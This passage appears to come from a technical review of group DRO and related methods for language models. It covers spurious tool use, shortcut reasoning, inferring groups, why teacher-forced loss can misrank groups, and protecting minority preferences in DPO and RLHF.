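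The way a model solves a problem can also change during training. In a run with noise in 1% of the problems and 10% of the steps, Wang and colleagues found that the model first relied on its written step and later ignored it. A group label that describes how the model reached its answer would therefore become outdated. The models had only three layers and were trained on next-token prediction, so the noise thresholds may not carry over to large models.

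### Agents that search for the wrong reason

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, extended Sagawa and colleagues' framework from labels to tools. They studied an agent, a 7-billion-parameter language model that can search the web or run Python code while it works on a question. The training data were 500 factual questions, which benefit from a web search, and 500 maths problems, which benefit from Python. They attached a meaningless cue to all the questions of one kind, such as "Source: [WEB_INDEX_742]" before every factual question. They then trained the agent with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

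The cue was always present on factual questions, where searching tended to earn the reward. The agent could therefore learn to search when it saw the cue instead of when it needed information. To test this, Yang and colleagues gave the trained agent each maths problem twice, once with the cue and once without. They counted a tool choice as spurious if the cue made it much more likely and the tool did not improve the chance of a right answer.

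The table gives results for three cues that suggest looking something up, each from a separate training run. DeepMath contains difficult maths problems and GSM8K contains school-level ones. Each pair of figures shows the result with the cue first, then without it.

| Cue in training | Test problems | Accuracy, % | Problems with a search, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web index | DeepMath | 53.4 / 54.0 | 22.6 / 2.7 |
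| Web index | GSM8K | 83.0 / 84.4 | 40.1 / 0.9 |
| "[REFERENCE]" | DeepMath | 56.4 / 57.8 | 9.5 / 1.8 |
| "[REFERENCE]" | GSM8K | 86.4 / 89.2 | 21.3 / 1.2 |
| Instruction to put the answer in tags | DeepMath | 48.8 / 57.4 | 23.4 / 1.7 |
| Instruction to put the answer in tags | GSM8K | 81.6 / 93.4 | 9.5 / 0.0 |

The largest increase in needless searches was 39.2 percentage points. The first row shows why groups based on final answers can fail to reveal the fault. The cue made searches eight times as common on DeepMath, but accuracy fell by only 0.6 points. Suppose group DRO had two groups, problems with the cue and problems without it, and used the error rate as the loss. With a step size of 0.1 and equal starting weights, the group with the cue would hold only 51.5% of the weight after 100 rounds. Accuracy does sometimes reveal the fault. With the instruction about tags, accuracy on GSM8K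 was almost 12 points lower when the cue was present, while a model trained without the cue scored 89.2% whether or not the cue was present.

Group DRO would also have had difficulty here because the training data contain no maths problems with the cue, which is the group that exposes the shortcut. No choice of weights can emphasise an empty group. Yang and colleagues also tried weaker correlations, using the instruction about tags as the cue. When 90% of the training questions with the cue were factual, the cue still added 12.1 points of needless searching on DeepMath. It added 11.7 points at 80% and none at 70%. Adding counterexamples may therefore be enough in some cases, but the experiments did not include group DRO, so they don't show whether reweighting a few counterexamples would work as well.

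Cues that suggest programming, such as the header of a Python notebook, had no comparable effect when Yang and colleagues attached them to the maths problems. On factual questions, the cue's effect on Python use was at most 1.4 points larger than in a model trained without the cue. This is probably because the agent had not learned to do the maths any better. Over 30 training steps, its validation accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while on DeepMath it stayed between 45% and 50%.

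The programming cues might also have been too weak, so Yang and colleagues swapped the cues between the two tasks. Search cues on maths problems produced no shortcut. Programming cues on factual questions raised needless searching by at most 3.5 points, far less than search cues did. They concluded that the shortcut can form only after an agent becomes competent with a tool, and that it is much stronger when the cue's meaning fits the tool. The evidence for the role of competence comes from two kinds of task, one model and one random seed per run, and search and Python differ in other ways that could matter.

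Their remedy uses no groups. A second language model, GPT-5 Nano, judges whether a competent model could have answered without each tool call. Every unnecessary call subtracts 0.5 from the reward, so a right answer scores 0.5 with one needless search and 0 with two. This reduced searches on the maths problems to 0.3% or less, with or without the cue. Accuracy mostly matched or exceeded that of the model trained without a cue, but on DeepMath with the web-index cue it was 55.2% instead of 59.0%. The reward was tested only on maths, where searches are rarely useful, so it may also discourage useful searches on factual questions. It also shifts part of the difficulty to the judge, which has to recognise bad steps.

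### Group DRO on tasks with a known shortcut

*Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes group DRO in its comparison. Despite the title, the tasks are binary classification and the model is a transformer with about 3.2 million parameters. In one task, the model decides whether two numbers add up to at least 10, and the shortcut is to check only whether the first is at least 5. The other two tasks imitate financial compliance and causal reasoning. In each, 70% of the 2,000 training examples follow the shortcut rule and 30% follow the true rule.

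Group DRO used annotations of the shortcut. The table shows averages over the three tasks, in per cent. Clean examples are those where the shortcut gives the right answer.

| Method | Accuracy on clean examples | Accuracy where the shortcut is wrong | Reasoning consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average training | 68.8 | 19.4 | 55.9 |
| Group DRO | 73.5 | 36.0 | 61.5 |
| Removing high-confidence examples | 74.7 | 54.6 | 64.7 |
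| Cao and colleagues' method | 92.5 | 87.9 | 85.5 |

Group DRO improved all three scores, but its accuracy was still below 50% on examples where the shortcut is wrong. Most of its gain came from the arithmetic task, where accuracy on those examples rose from 3.2% to 48.0%, compared with a rise of less than three percentage points in each of the other two tasks. The reasoning score adds little information about the arithmetic task because it is identical to the clean accuracy for every method in the breakdown.

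The winning method gives a training example less weight if its gradient points away from the one that would improve performance on a validation set, or if most of the gradient comes from the answer tokens instead of the reasoning tokens. It then removes part of the suspect gradients. On examples where the shortcut is wrong, reweighting alone reached 40.1% accuracy, not far above group DRO, while the full method reached 87.9%.

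The validation set gives this method a large advantage, since all 500 of its examples follow the true rule. A developer who had such a set for free text would already have solved much of the problem. If the training labels follow the shortcut rule even when it is wrong, many of them are false. Waterbirds does not have this problem, because every bird is labelled correctly. The results show that group annotations were not enough on these tasks, but they are weak evidence about a large model that writes out its reasoning.

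### Finding groups without labels

When data has no group labels, developers can cluster it or label it by hand, as Delzer and Bender note. GEORGE, the method in *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020), clusters a model's internal features to estimate the missing labels and then applies group DRO. Clusters tend to follow whatever varies most in the features, which may not be what misleads the model.

In *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2021) tested topic clusters on a case where topic is irrelevant. They added "so ," to the start of 95% of negative film reviews and 5% of positive ones, which gives four groups based on sentiment and whether the review starts with "so ,". They also used two tweet datasets in which offensive or hateful labels correlate with markers of minority dialects.

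An alternative to clusters is to train a second language model as an adversary. It starts by modelling the training data, then shifts probability towards examples on which the classifier has a high loss. Each example's weight is its new probability divided by its original one. A limit on the total shift keeps the adversary from concentrating on a few unusual examples. Because the adversary models text instead of storing a separate weight for each example, similar examples tend to gain weight together.

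The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. Only the last row uses the true groups.

| Method | Film reviews | Tweets, smaller set | Tweets, larger set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average training | 2.2 | 53.2 | 19.6 |
| Topic clusters | 5.2 | 45.3 | 16.5 |
| Learned adversary | 35.0 | 69.1 | 30.3 |
| Group DRO with known groups | 67.7 | 74.5 | 55.2 |

Topic clusters did worse than training on the average loss on both sets of tweets. The adversary did better on every dataset, but on the reviews and the larger set of tweets it achieved at most about half of the improvement that came from knowing the groups. On the reviews, it lowered average accuracy from 95.1% to 84.2%.

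An adversarial network can also learn the groups. *AGRO* (Paranjape, Dasigi and colleagues, 2022) trains a network to give each example a probability of belonging to each group. Training alternates between changing the groups to raise the worst-group loss and updating the classifier to lower it. On the negation group in MultiNLI, accuracy was 75.8% with training on the average loss, 82.3% with the learned groups and 84.2% with the known groups. On blond men in CelebA, the figures were 39.6%, 69.2% and 86.8%.

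GEORGE's clusters gave only 54.3% accuracy on the negation group, but much of that failure came from choosing the wrong version of the model. GEORGE reached 76.0% when Paranjape and colleagues selected models by their accuracy on the known group. They also showed people four examples from a discovered group and asked which of two new examples belonged with them. People chose correctly 70.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One group contained contradictions in which the two sentences had words of opposite meaning. The groups therefore had some recognisable content, although people often could not see it. The network also relies on each example's correct label and the classifier's probabilities for all the labels, and a model that writes free text has no equivalent short list of labels.

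A compromise is to keep rough predefined groups and reweight the examples within them. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) describes one such method, group-conditional DRO, for cases where the groups do not match the spurious feature. Training can then emphasise neglected examples within a group, but this brings back some of the risk of emphasising noise.

All these methods share a limit that better clustering cannot remove. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, proved that inputs and labels alone do not determine which features are spurious. In their example, each image has a shape and a colour. The shape matches the label 75% of the time and the colour matches it 85% of the time. The data could come from either of two processes:

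| | Shape matches the label | Colour matches the label |
|---|---|---|
| Colour is spurious | 75% in both halves of the data | 80% in one half, 90% in the other |
| Shape is spurious | 80% in one half, 70% in the other | 85% in both halves |

Once the halves are mixed, the two processes produce the same data. Both features match the label in 63.75% of the examples, only the shape in 11.25%, only the colour in 21.25% and neither in 3.75%. No algorithm can determine from these frequencies which feature will fail later. Lin and colleagues tested a method that infers the groups, and it scored 67.2% when the colour was spurious but 17.8% when the shape was. A method given the half each example came from scored 66.4% and 84.7%. Inferred groups therefore always depend on an assumption, such as that the model learns the spurious feature first. Extra information, such as when or where each example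 was collected, can replace the assumption if it is related to how the spurious feature varies.

Counterfactual pairs, like those of Yang and colleagues, supply such information directly because the developer changes one feature and keeps the rest, but the developer has to suspect that feature first. What counts as a shortcut also depends on what is measured. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) counts a piece of reasoning as a shortcut only if the answer passes with a hint and fails without it. By that standard, an agent that searches because of a cue but gets the maths right either way is not taking a shortcut.

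Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, removed the suspected feature from the training data. They had a language model replace the events in logic and causal reasoning problems with random letters, so that "husbands set the alarm" might become "A = 1", and fine-tuned on the result. With 100 training examples, models of about 3 billion parameters did better than with ordinary fine-tuning, including on problems unlike those in training. This works because the descriptions of the events should not affect the logic. It would not work for medical advice or a short story, where the task depends mostly on what the words mean.

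### When coarse groups are enough

Many developers do not need groups for individual steps. If they are concerned that a model does badly in some languages or on some tasks, languages and tasks are the right groups, and the labels already exist. *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) uses tasks as groups in reinforcement learning, although strict worst-task training can put nearly all the weight on one task. Coarse groups also have enough examples for reliable averages. Sagawa and colleagues' test with 64 inexact groups showed that group DRO can tolerate some mismatch between the groups used in training and the groups of interest.

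Training with groups chosen for one problem sometimes helps with others. When Paranjape and colleagues trained on CelebA with groups based on gender, accuracy on blond people with glasses rose from 53.8% to 82.7%. They attributed this to overlap between the groups. On MultiNLI, training with groups based on negation did not help with another difficult group, defined by how many words the two sentences share. Accuracy on that group fell from 45.5% to 43.1%.

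Coarse groups fail when a shortcut works for most of a group. In an invented example, a model has an error rate of 2% on the 95% of task A's problems where a shortcut works, and 60% on the rest. Its average error on task A is 4.9%, so if its error rate on task B is 8% throughout, group DRO shifts weight to B and does nothing to discourage the shortcut. Grouping by task would not have helped in Yang and colleagues' main experiment either, because every factual question had the cue and no maths problem did.

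Finer groups are more practical for validation than for training, because validation needs far fewer labelled examples. Michel and colleagues used group labels only to decide when to stop training and which settings to keep. On the larger set of tweets, worst-group accuracy rose from 19.6% to 34.1% for average training and from 30.3% to 47.6% for the learned adversary. On the smaller set, it stayed at about 53% for average training and fell from 69.1% to 63.1% for the adversary.

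## Does the loss on given text show how well a model will write?

Group DRO ranks groups by their loss, so even well-chosen groups help only if the model fails most on the groups with high loss. This is roughly true for a classifier. But a language model chooses hundreds of tokens per answer, and its average loss under teacher forcing, where it predicts each token from the given text before it, may not show how often whole answers are right when the model continues from its own text.

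### A lower loss with more failures

Suppose problems in group A take 200 steps, with a 0.5% chance that the model makes an error at each step, and problems in group B take 10 steps, with a 2% chance at each. Suppose also that each step has one right continuation, errors are independent, and a single error makes the answer wrong. The model then solves a problem in group A with probability 0.995²⁰⁰ and one in group B with probability 0.98¹⁰.

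| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average log loss per step | 0.0050 | 0.0202 |
| Total log loss per problem | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Problems solved | 37% | 82% |

Group DRO shifts weight to group B because B's loss per step is four times that of group A, although the model fails far more often on A. With a step size of 0.5, equal starting weights and fixed losses, B would hold 68% of the weight after 100 rounds and more than 99.9% after 1,000. If training improved only B, weight would keep shifting to B until B's error rate per step fell to 0.5%. The model would then solve 95% of the problems in B but still only 37% of those in A. Halving the error rate per step would raise the share of problems solved from 37% to 61% in A and from 82% to 90% in B.

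Adding up the losses instead of averaging them would rank these two groups correctly, but only because each problem has one acceptable answer. In free text, the total grows with length and includes loss from harmless differences in wording.

Averaging the loss over prompts can also mislead. Suppose that in group C the model gives the right answer a probability of one third on every prompt, while in group D the probability is almost 1 on 90% of prompts and 0.001 on the rest. The average log loss per answer is 1.10 for C and 0.69 for D. With one try per prompt, the model solves 33% of C and 90% of D. With ten tries, it solves 98% of C and still 90% of D, so D becomes the worse group although its loss is lower. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar conflict in a graph reasoning task. As training went on, the model's KL divergence from the data kept falling,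 but its chance of producing a good answer within many tries could get worse.

### Errors that multiply and errors that the model repairs

The figure of 37% depends on the assumption that errors are independent and that the model never corrects them. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used the same assumptions to calculate how long a task a model can complete. If each step is right with probability p, the model has an even chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps without a mistake. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 138 at 99.5%, so a small gain in accuracy per step can double the length of task a model can handle.

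They then tested whether accuracy per step stays constant. They gave each model a dictionary that paired words with numbers. In each turn, the model had to look up a word and add its number to a running total, which required no planning. Most of the models were almost always right on the first turn. But among the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, which answered without writing out any reasoning, even the best was less than 50% likely to have made no mistakes by turn 15.

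To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the model's answers was wrong. The model's accuracy on turn 100 fell as that share rose, and using a larger model did not remove the effect. The constant-error formula therefore overestimates the accuracy of such models. A loss measured after correct text cannot measure this effect, because the text contains none of the model's errors.

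Reasoning models did much better. Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning were equally accurate on turn 100 whether the record of earlier answers was full of errors or correct. Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could complete in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 completed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. Under the constant-error formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps. The models date from 2025, and long sums are simpler than most real tasks, so these figures do not apply directly to other work.

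Reasoning models can also repair mistakes partway through an answer. In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied seven models with up to 8 billion parameters. They took one written solution per maths problem and had the model finish it 64 times from each token. They called a token a cliff if it sharply lowered the share of correct endings. Of 358 solutions with at least one cliff, 32.4% still reached the right answer. In one, the chance of success fell to 16% and then rose to 80% after the model wrote "But wait" and began to correct its arithmetic.

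Other evidence is less encouraging. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports mixed results when models correct their reasoning without outside feedback. It cites a comparison in which GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its own errors, while a much more accurate model corrected only 16.7%, perhaps because its remaining errors were harder to find. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) reports an average accuracy gap of about 43% between 5-step and 95-step procedures, and found that models rarely recovered after a wrong first answer. That test measures whether models revise an answer they have already given, which may be harder than fixing a step before answering. *LEAD* (2026) argues that larger models make fewer errors per step but that long tasks still need to be split up.

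The ranking in the first example could reverse if the model corrected some of its own errors. If it corrected 80% of its errors on group A and none on group B, it would solve about 82% of the problems in each. If it corrected 90% of its errors on A, it would solve 90% of the problems in A and still about 82% of those in B, so B would be the right group to emphasise. The teacher-forced loss would be the same in every case, because it does not measure what the model does after it makes a mistake.

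### How an average hides the decisive tokens

Some tokens affect the final answer much more than others. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) gives the example of asking a model who the British head of state is. The model may answer differently if it first writes that the current year is 2021 rather than 2024. Ko and colleagues studied wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B to problems from GSM1K, a maths test. They restarted the model just before and just after the first "cliff", a token that sharply lowers the chance of a right answer. The model reached the right answer 60% of the time when restarted before that token and 23% of the time when restarted after it.

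A single decisive token barely changes the average loss over a long text. Suppose a solution has 500 tokens, of which 499 have an average loss of 0.5 and one decides whether the answer is right. The average loss is 0.499 if the model gives the right choice a probability of 0.9, and 0.504 if it gives it a probability of 0.1. The chance of success falls from 90% to 10%, but the loss rises by less than 1%. Another group with slightly less predictable wording and an average loss of 0.51 would still receive more weight. Subtracting a good baseline removes the effect of the wording, but the remaining difference is only 0.004, and a small error in the baseline can hide it.

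In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined more than a million tokens of mathematical reasoning generated by Qwen3-8B. At about half of the positions, the model gave almost all the probability to one token. The positions with the highest entropy, where the probability was most spread out, often held words such as "however" and "suppose", which can change the direction of the reasoning. In reinforcement learning, training on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy worked about as well as training on all of them for an 8-billion-parameter model, and better for a 32-billion-parameter one.

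Computing each group's loss from the uncertain tokens alone would miss many of the decisive ones. In Qwen3-8B, Ko and colleagues found that 47.9% of the cliffs were tokens that the model had been nearly certain to write. Finding cliffs directly requires answers that a program can check and takes a lot of compute. Their experiment used 4,047 GPU-hours for 1,610 combinations of model and problem. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a search that uses less compute, repeatedly dividing a solution to locate its "pivotal tokens", but it can miss some of them.

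The average loss per token can approach zero even when the model always fails. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, proved this for a transformer, the usual design for language models, copying a string of 0s and 1s. If the model copies some string correctly and with near certainty at every length, there are other long strings that it copies wrongly with almost no average loss. Their test used a string of 0s and the same string with a 1 at the end. As the strings get longer, the model responds to both in nearly the same way and gets the final 1 wrong. The loss on that token has an upper limit, so averaging it over a longer string brings it closer to zero. Experiments with a small transformer and with Gemma 3 4B showed the same trend, although the Gemma results were noisy.

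If a group contained only long strings ending in a one, its loss would be close to zero, so group DRO would give it little weight. Even giving it all the weight would not help much. Veličković and colleagues proved that the gradient approaches zero along with the loss, and a group weight cannot exceed one, so it cannot restore a training signal that averaging has removed.

### A shortcut that every group contains

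Teacher forcing can also prevent a model from learning the right choice. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) demonstrated this with the path-star task. The model receives a graph in which several arms of equal length lead out from one start node, with the connections listed in random order. It also receives a goal at the end of one arm and has to write the path from start to goal.

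Suppose the arms are 7→3→9→4 and 7→5→1→8, and the goal is 8. The only real decision is whether to begin with 3 or 5, which the model can make by working backwards from 8 to 1 to 5. During teacher forcing, however, the model receives the correct 5 before it has to predict 1, so it only needs to find 5→1 in the list. The same shortcut works for 8. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once the model has learned the shortcut, it can learn to work backwards only from the first choice, and that single token gives no separate feedback on the steps needed to find it.

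Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several models on 200,000 graphs until the models fitted every training example. On new graphs of the same shape, the models chose an arm at random, so their accuracy was about 50% for two arms and 20% for five. When the researchers supplied a random first node, the models almost always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. Training the models to write the path in reverse solved the problem, because each step back from the goal has only one possible continuation. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reproduced the failure and found that the first node remained hard to learn even in isolation.

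A model can have a low average loss and still usually choose the wrong arm. With five arms of four nodes each, a model that guesses the first node and gets the rest right has an average loss of 0.40 per node. With 100 nodes per arm, the average falls to 0.016, but the model still chooses the right arm only 20% of the time. On the training graphs, even this small loss disappeared because the models had memorised the answers.

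Unlike Waterbirds, the path-star data contain no training examples in which the shortcut gives a wrong answer. If a developer groups the graphs by their number of arms, each group contains the same shortcut and the same hard first choice. Reweighting the groups changes how often the model sees each kind of graph, but no group penalises the shortcut. Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test group DRO, but they argued that even unlimited data of this kind would not remove the shortcut.

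*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) showed that the failure is less general than it first appeared. Small models learned the task on small graphs when Frydenlund hid or replaced some of the preceding nodes during training, used trees instead of simple arms, or asked for paths to nodes partway along an arm. He argued that these changes work because they break the search into smaller problems, and that blocking the shortcut is not essential. None of the methods worked well as the graphs grew, and he doubted that the failure would be as severe on complex tasks.

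One of his results also limits the argument against reweighting. Mixing graphs with arms of different lengths made the task learnable, so groups based on length could differ in useful ways. A model learns from the short graphs part of what it needs for the long ones, and changing their share might help. But the benefit would come from variety in the data, which group DRO cannot create if every graph has the same length.

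Changing the training objective can also help. Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the preceding answer tokens with a meaningless symbol, so that the model had to predict the whole path from the graph. This worked on some of the easier graphs. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) also trained the model to predict its own next internal state, and reports success on every graph shape it tested. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) used a tree task without the shortcut. The model began to learn planning with ordinary training, but training it to predict several tokens at once still worked better.

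### Which prompts count and which situations the model meets

Robotics researchers encountered the gap between training and use long before language models became common. In imitation learning, a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded decisions. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that one mistake can take the learner into a state the expert never visited. A learner that makes mistakes with probability ε in the expert's states can make up to T²ε mistakes when it acts on its own for T steps, instead of the Tε one might expect.

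For a language model, the state is the prompt and the text so far. In group A from the first example, the model would make an average of one mistake per 200 steps if mistakes had no effect on later steps. If every step after the first mistake were also wrong, it would make an average of 74 mistakes per 200 steps.

Their remedy, DAgger, lets the learner act, has the expert give the correct action for each state the learner reached, and adds those examples to the training data. Repeating this teaches the learner how to continue from its own mistakes. The number of mistakes then grows in proportion to T, if the expert could recover from them.

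Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that ordinary imitation can do better than the older bound suggests. A model trained with the log loss need not do worse on longer tasks if it can represent the expert exactly and the total reward for a task stays within a fixed range. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap to the expert did not widen as tasks got longer, and simplified tests on text gave broadly similar results.

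Real models may not be able to represent the source of their training text exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that when they can't, any method that minimises a sum of losses over tokens can amplify the unavoidable error by a factor that grows with the length of the text. Group DRO with a single group is one such method, and adding groups does not change how it measures the loss within each group.

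Group weights determine only how much the prompts in each group count. Within a group, the loss still comes from predicting each token after the reference text, even where the model would have written something else. A developer can collect solutions that contain a mistake and its correction, put them in a group and let the weights emphasise them. This may teach the model to recover from some mistakes, but they are the mistakes of whoever wrote the solutions. To train on the situations that its own mistakes create, the model has to produce some of the training text, as in DAgger and reinforcement learning.

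## Can group DRO protect minorities in preference training?

In preference training, developers fit either a reward model or the language model itself to people's choices between pairs of answers. People disagree about which answers are better, and a model fitted to the average choice mostly follows the majority. Group DRO might correct this if each group is a set of people, such as survey respondents from one country. It also needs few changes, because preference training uses the same loss as a classifier with two labels.

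### From a choice to a loss

Preference training usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which every answer y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y). The probability that a person prefers answer w to answer l is

σ( r(x, w) − r(x, l) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Fitting a reward model means minimising the log loss on people's choices, with "first answer better" and "second answer better" as the labels.

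In the older approach, reinforcement learning then trains the language model to earn a high average reward. A penalty of β times the KL divergence keeps it close to a reference model, usually the model as it was after supervised fine-tuning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the known solution to this problem:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x).

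Here π and π_ref are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model give to an answer. Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one, but it is a sum over all possible answers, so computing it is impractical. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x).

The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference between their rewards. Putting that difference into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

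−log σ( β log[ π(w | x) / π_ref(w | x) ] − β log[ π(l | x) / π_ref(l | x) ] ).

The quantity inside σ is the margin. Before training it is zero for every pair, so every group starts with a loss of 0.69. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.63 if training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one.

Two of the earlier difficulties are smaller in preference training. A low group loss limits the share of pairs ranked wrongly, just as it limits the error rate of other classifiers. The reference model also acts as a baseline, because text to which the trained model and the reference model assign the same probability adds nothing to the margin.

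### The worst-off group of people

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method that minimises the highest average DPO loss among groups of people. The method is called GRPO for short, but it is unrelated to Group Relative Policy Optimization.

Their algorithm alternates between updating the group weights and the model, much like that of Sagawa and colleagues. It draws examples from the groups in proportion to their size, then scales up the losses and gradients of small groups to compensate. Apart from this scaling and a constant, each step changes the model's parameters in the direction

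q × σ(−margin) × [ ∇ log π(w | x) − ∇ log π(l | x) ],

where q is the group's weight and ∇ is the gradient. The bracket raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The middle factor, which ordinary DPO also has, is 0.12 for a pair with a margin of 2 and 0.88 for one with a margin of −2. A pair therefore counts for more if the model ranks it wrongly or if its group has had high losses.

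For convex losses, Ramesh and colleagues proved that after T steps the gap to the best possible worst-group loss is at most proportional to 1/√T. The DPO loss is convex if training changes only the last layer and the reference model gives all answers equal probability. In their bound, the number of steps needed is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of the data, so a group of 1% needs ten times as many as a group of 10%. The proof does not cover their language model experiment, in which they fine-tuned all the layers.

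The prompt includes a group label, such as the name of a country, whereas the Waterbirds classifier receives no such label as input. Ramesh and colleagues proved that, with this label and a given reward function, the worst-group version of the reinforcement learning problem has the same solution as the ordinary version, because the model can give each group its own best answer. The worst-group objective can therefore help only when limited capacity, data or training time forces a trade-off between groups.

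They first tested the method on simulated data in which two groups chose among eight actions, with 300 pairs and 20 random seeds. When the groups differed only in size (80% and 20%), weighting each group by its inverse size did almost as well as the robust method. The robust method had a clearer advantage when one group's choices were also harder to learn.

They also tried identity preference optimisation (IPO), which uses a squared loss to aim for a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one. In one simple simulation, the robust version of IPO had a lower worst-group loss than ordinary IPO but chose worse actions, with larger reward errors.

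### A survey answered with one letter

Ramesh and colleagues tested robust IPO on real opinions using Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, and survey questions on topics such as politics and religion. The groups were respondents from Nigeria (572 questions), Egypt (570), India (376), China (309) and Japan (712). For each question, the chosen answer was the most popular option in the country, and the rejected answer was another option picked at random. Over five random seeds, robust IPO had lower worst-group loss and higher worst-group accuracy (the share of pairs ranked correctly) than ordinary IPO.

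The prompts listed lettered options, and the target answer was a single letter. The test therefore had a small, fixed set of outputs, like the original experiments with classifiers, and does not show that the method improves written answers. The training data also leave out minority preferences within a country. If 40% of respondents choose A, 35% choose B and 25% choose C, only A appears as a preferred answer. The test sets were small, with about 31 questions for China, so one question changes the accuracy for China by about three percentage points.

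Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers no significant advantage when groups have similar amounts of data and are equally difficult. In the survey, the two worst groups were already behind after supervised fine-tuning, before preference training began.

### Maximising the lowest reward

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses several reward models and does not require data on who belongs to which group. The method assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices, retrains each reward model on the choices of its assigned annotators, and repeats both steps. It then uses reinforcement learning to train one language model for all the groups. Each training step finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the language model to raise that group's reward, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model.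 Unlike group robust preference optimisation, the method scores answers that the language model has written.

A single reward model learns the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by group size. Chakraborty and colleagues proved that each group's resulting loss has a lower bound that rises as the group gets smaller or its preferences more distinctive. In one test with two groups of equal size, a single reward model predicted 66.8% of one group's choices and 70.4% of the other's. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, the model predicted 71.6% of the first group's choices and 42.0% of the second's, which is worse than guessing for the minority.

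They then trained Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on three pairs of simulated groups. GPT-4 acted as the annotators and judged the results. The table shows the percentage of the time GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's. The first figure in each cell is for group A, the majority in the 10:1 data, and the second is for group B.

| Training | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
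|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model, 10:1 data | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |
| One reward model, 1:1 data | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |

MaxMin-RLHF had the highest win rate for group B in every pair. Its reward models appear to have been trained on an even split of annotators, so the second row is the closest comparison. Over that row, MaxMin-RLHF gained 8.0, 2.0 and 2.9 points for group B. With only 50 test prompts, a win rate near 50% has a sampling error of about seven points. The larger gains over the first row probably reflect balanced data as well as the new objective.

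In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) tested what happens when the minority is also scarce in the data. A separate reward model for a small group has few choices to learn from, so group DRO may prioritise the right group but optimise the wrong reward. Their alternative learns common traits from everyone's choices and how to weight those traits for each group. They simulated the preferences with formulas. In film reviews, the majority wanted short reviews and the minority wanted short, positive ones. In maths, both groups gave some credit for correct answers, but the majority preferred short solutions and the minority detailed ones. The table shows the generated answers' average score under the minority's formula.

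| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, shared traits | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, shared traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Training with the true formulas instead of learned rewards scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on maths. Sharing traits helped most when the minority was small, but MaxMin-RLHF did better on maths at minority shares of 15% and 20%. The maths model had 1.5 billion parameters and the review model was GPT-2. Both are smaller than Tulu2-7B, so these results do not show how either method behaves at larger scale.

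### Rewards without a common scale

Choosing the group with the lowest reward requires comparing rewards between groups, but pairwise choices do not put those rewards on a common scale. As Rafailov and colleagues point out, adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt does not change the predicted choices or the best policy for that reward. However, adding 10 to all of one group's rewards can stop MaxMin-RLHF from ever treating that group as the worst off. Developers can set each group's average reward to zero on some reference answers, but that assumes all the groups are equally satisfied with those answers.

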